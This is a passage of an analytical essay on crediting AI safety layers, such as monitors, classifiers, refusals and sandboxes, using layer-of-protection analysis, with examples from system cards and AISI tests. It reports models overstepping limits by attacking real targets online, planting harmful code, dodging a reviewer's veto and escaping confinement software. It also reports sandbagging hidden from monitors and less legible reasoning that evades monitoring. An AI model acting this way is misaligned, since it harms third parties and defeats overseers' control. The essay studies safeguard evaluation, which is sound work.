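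Suppose the controller fails once in ten years. The alarm, together with the operator who responds to it, fails to prevent the accident one time in ten, and a separate emergency valve fails one time in a hundred. If everything is independent, the accident rate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

or once in 10,000 years.

Now suppose the alarm takes its reading from the controller's own sensor, and that sensor causes half of the controller's failures. In those cases the alarm stays silent. The rate becomes

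(0.05 × 1 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.00055 per year,

or about once in 1,800 years. The strict rule in LOPA would give the alarm no credit at all, because it isn't independent of the initiating event.

| Treatment of the alarm | Accidents per year | Alarm's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Assume it is independent | 0.0001 | 10 |
| Calculate the effect of the shared sensor | 0.00055 | 1.8 |
| Apply the strict rule | 0.001 | 1 |

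The strict rule is too pessimistic here, but its error is smaller than that of assuming independence, which is too optimistic. Jin points out in *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* that many real plants have layers that depend on each other to some extent. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes layers that are "almost" independent but share electricity, compressed air or cooling water.

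Most AI layers are of this kind, and under a strict reading of the rule nearly all of them would get no credit. That seems wasteful when a monitor demonstrably stops two thirds of a model's failures. An evaluator who has measured the monitor's in-stack miss rate doesn't need to assume independence, because that rate already includes any overlap between the layers' failures. But they should use the rate's upper confidence limit. A monitor that caught all 20 failures in a test might still miss 14% of failures, so the test supports crediting it with about a sevenfold reduction.

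### Applying the rules to an AI monitor

In LOPA the initiating event and the layers are separate, but an AI model can cause the initiating event or act as a layer. When a criminal asks for malware, the request is the initiating event and the model's refusal is a layer. When an agent oversteps its instructions unprompted, the model's own error is the initiating event, so its good judgement can't also count as a layer, because it has already failed. A monitor that relies on the model's written reasoning isn't fully independent of that event either, because the model that made the error also wrote the reasoning.

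How much credit OpenAI's misalignment monitor for GPT-6 Astra deserves depends on how quickly the harm happens. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions, but it runs alongside the agent instead of approving each action in advance, and OpenAI warns that harm can occur before it intervenes. It might deserve a good deal of credit against an attack that takes hours, but very little against a single command that deletes a database.

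The monitor's coverage also depends on how a customer reaches the model. OpenAI doesn't apply it in one programming interface, Chat Completions, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through another interface, the monitor can trigger an alert but not an automatic pause, so it prevents nothing unless a person responds in time.

Outsiders may also find it hard to audit a monitor of this type. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. AISI had planned to use such summaries for its own monitoring.

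### What a passed joint test supports

Suppose a stack faces 1,000 harmful requests and none leads to harm. The table lists three conclusions people may draw from this, each needing more support than the one above it.

| Conclusion | What has to be true | Additional evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The stack performed well on these cases | The test used the deployed configuration and judged the outcomes correctly | A record of the versions that ran, and a check of some outcomes by hand |
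| Each layer works | Each layer would stop a large share of the failures that reach it | Every layer's verdict on every case, with enough model failures to test the monitor |
| The stack will stay safe after the model or monitor changes | The change doesn't raise the model's failure rate or the monitor's miss rate by much | Joint and separate tests of the new combination, including new kinds of task |

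The result supports the conclusion about these cases almost directly. It also supports a modest forecast, with 95% confidence, that the leak rate is below 0.3% on requests drawn in the same way. Neither depends on knowing which layer prevented leaks.

It doesn't follow that each layer works, because one good layer can mask the failure of another.

OpenAI's card illustrates why a result may not hold when the model changes. OpenAI put several models into simulated workplaces and counted unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions on when the agent should stop and ask the user.

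| Model | Bad outcomes without the policy | Bad outcomes with the policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 12% |

An engineer who applied the policy's measured effect on Sol to Astra would have predicted a rate of about 1.4%, half the actual figure. The policy hadn't become worse, but it prevented few of the errors that Astra still made, much like the safety monitor on Terrosi and colleagues' simulated car. The policy also works only if the model follows it, so it would fail LOPA's test of independence when the initiating event is the model ignoring instructions.

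A new model may also do things the old test never covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave staff limited access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways the existing tests had not captured, so repeating the old joint test would not have been enough. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access.

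### The UK institute's principles and example safety case

AISI's guidance to developers leaves room for both joint and separate tests. The AI Security Institute sets out five steps in its principles for safeguard evaluation:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must withstand.
2. List the safeguards, including those that restrict who gets access and those that keep the others working over time.
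3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim.

The institute also recommends that third parties gather some of the evidence or review what the developer has gathered. Following the five principles would catch many careless claims. But a developer could follow all of them and still run only a joint test, so they don't guarantee that anyone will know what each layer contributes.

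The example safety case, which AISI wrote with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, goes further. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing all the safeguards together is often impractical. A hypothetical developer therefore has testers attack the components separately and estimates how much effort an attacker would need to get past each one. It then combines these estimates to work out how much the safeguards slow attackers down overall. An "uplift model" turns that delay into an estimate of real-world harm, using additional evidence about what the AI can do and who might misuse it.

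Coupling matters most when the developer combines the estimates. Suppose an attacker needs 10 days to find a way past the filter and 20 days to find a way past the model's refusals. If the two tricks have nothing in common, the attacker needs 30 days. If the trick that defeats the model also defeats the filter, the attacker needs only 20 days, and the filter adds no delay. Adding the estimates can also understate the delay, because an attacker who can't tell which layer blocked a request may need much longer than 30 days. A joint attack on the model and filter together, even a short one, would help to show which of these cases is closest.

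The example also requires a continuous signal of risk after release, such as reports from a programme that pays people to find jailbreaks. If the estimated risk becomes too high, the developer has to improve the safeguards or change the deployment. This is a sensible way to deal with changing attacks, as long as the reports record which layers each jailbreak defeated. If the programme pays only for jailbreaks of the whole stack, the developer will not learn about a trick that defeats the filter until someone combines it with one that defeats the model.

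### What OpenAI tested alone and together

The system card for GPT-6 Astra contains both kinds of test.

| Test | Layers running | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks asking for severe biological harm | Model alone | 98.2% refused | 10.3% refused |
| Other severe biological requests | Model alone | 99.8% answered safely | 94.3% answered safely |
| Very hard security tasks with an off-limits system within reach | Model alone | 0% of runs attacked it | 55.4% of runs attacked it |
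| Biological requests chosen by SecureBio, an outside evaluator | Model and safeguards | 82.9% refused | 66.2% refused |

The jailbreak scores exaggerate the difference between the models. OpenAI's attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker that played no part in Astra's training, which makes Astra's own score more convincing.

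The first and last rows can't be combined to work out how often the safeguards miss the model's failures, because the two tests used different requests and different definitions of a refusal. SecureBio also allows for partial refusals, which a panel of models judges. Astra failed on 1.8% of the jailbreaks, and 17.1% of SecureBio's requests got an answer. Dividing the second figure by the first would give an impossible miss rate of 950%.

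OpenAI tested its misuse monitor separately, on borderline conversations, cases from its investigators, and synthetic examples. The monitor has two tiers, a fast classifier that picks out relevant topics and a slower model that decides whether to block. OpenAI reports the performance of the two tiers together, so they count as one layer here. That is reasonable for a safety case, but an engineer repairing the monitor would need to know which tier caused a miss.

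Codex's auto-review is a second model that can veto an agent's commands. To test it, OpenAI edited records of its employees' agents so that a permitted action became a forbidden one, making 30 such records in each of six categories, and counted how many the reviewer rejected. OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often the reviewer blocked ordinary work. As with other seeded faults, the edited records may not resemble real ones, but both tests measure the reviewer alone.

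The card also reports how an agent reacts to a veto, which replayed records can't show. After auto-review vetoed an action, Sol tried to get around the veto in 5% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI wrote this test after Astra's training had finished, so Astra could not have trained on it.

OpenAI trains the model's biological refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is a good aim, but only a count of the requests that get past both layers would show whether it worked.

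The four private companies that attacked the complete stack had some of the necessary information, because OpenAI told them which stage had blocked each attempt. They could therefore look for weak layers as well as complete failures. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new ones, which it then acted to block.

### Tests with the classifiers switched off

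AISI often tests models with the developer's cyber classifiers switched off, to learn what the models can and will do without them. In July 2026 it ran agents on a cyber security challenge 122 times. AISI later reported that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* confirms that both models ran without their classifiers.

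AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access. The programmer and blogger Willison argued that, with no classifiers and no network barrier, the result was "entirely unsurprising". The test had removed two layers, leaving mostly the models' own restraint. The 10 runs are strong evidence that this restraint can fail, but they don't show how often the same models would do such things in an ordinary product.

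AISI gave Astra similar challenges in a fully simulated environment. According to OpenAI's system card, in 60 of 499 runs (12%) Astra took malicious actions that nobody had asked for, such as trying to plant harmful code in software that others rely on.

If the classifiers were off, as in the July tests, this figure is the model failure rate for one type of task. The rate for the deployed product would be

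12% × share of these failures that the deployed safeguards miss.

If 12% of runs would end in harm without the classifiers, adding them could cut that to about 1% if they missed 10% of the harmful runs, or leave it at 12% if they missed all of them. A test without the classifiers can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

The result also differs from that of OpenAI's own test, in which Astra never attacked the off-limits system. Small changes in the task can matter a lot. In AISI's simulations, Astra misbehaved in only 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. AISI adds that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and it isn't clear how much this affected its actions. So testers need to choose cases as carefully for a separate test of the model as for a joint test.

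OpenAI's published capability scores raise a similar issue. *Path to Astra* notes that its cyber results reflect Daybreak Blue, a special form of access for approved defenders, and not the default product. In one category of advanced security work, the system card reports that Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Anyone quoting a score therefore has to say which configuration produced it.

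The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages this sort of testing. Under the code, evaluators should have adequate access to a model, which can include the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a "helpful-only" version if one exists. OpenAI (2026) has published a governance framework explaining how its practices align with the code.

Such access matters because refusals can hide what a model can do. On 60 questions about practical problems in making biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning level. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. The true score is between the two, and testing a version that didn't refuse would narrow the range.

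### A better-behaved model that is harder to monitor

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. Astra's written reasoning is shorter and less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model has much more control over what it writes in that reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer.

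How much credit a monitor may be given depends heavily on the scenario. OpenAI had to instruct Astra to misbehave in these tests because it rarely did so on its own.

| Instructed behaviour | What the monitor could see | Share it detected |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking an off-limits system | Reasoning and actions | 100% |
| Deliberately doing badly on a knowledge test, and hiding it | Reasoning only | Below 11% (nearly 100% for Sol) |
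| Deliberately doing badly on the same test | Everything, using the first stage of OpenAI's live monitor | Close to 0% (also for Sol) |

A safety case could give a monitor substantial credit against an open attack, where the actions themselves are suspicious. It should give the live monitor's first stage almost no credit against a model that hides its abilities. Both judgments are based on miss rates for seeded failures, and those rates might be different for a model that misbehaved for reasons of its own.

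Astra is harder to monitor, which also complicates the evidence that it is better aligned than Sol. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But the monitor may have missed more of Astra's failures. If it caught 90% of Sol's serious failures, Sol had about 81. Astra would have had just as many if the monitor caught only 42% of its serious failures.

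A drop that large seems unlikely. In a separate sabotage test, a specialised monitor with full visibility missed almost nothing, and several of OpenAI's other alignment tests didn't depend on reading the model's reasoning. Still, some of the improvement may come from failures the monitor missed. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, was cautious about the low rates of misbehaviour it measured, because about half of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting included a mention of being tested.

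OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes efforts to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it validated its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment.

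A safety case built on these three would use alignment to estimate how often the model attempts something harmful, and then credit containment and monitoring with stopping it. The credit containment deserves depends on the model, though it seems to depend on it less than monitoring's does, because a sandbox doesn't rely on what the model writes about its intentions. OpenAI asked its models to break through 22 pieces of software of the kind that helps to confine AI agents. Sol broke through one and Astra broke through ten. OpenAI says that its security doesn't rest on these components alone, since further barriers surround them. But a developer that had credited them based on Sol's result would have had to cut that credit sharply when it replaced Sol with Astra, even though Astra attempted less harm in most of OpenAI's own tests.
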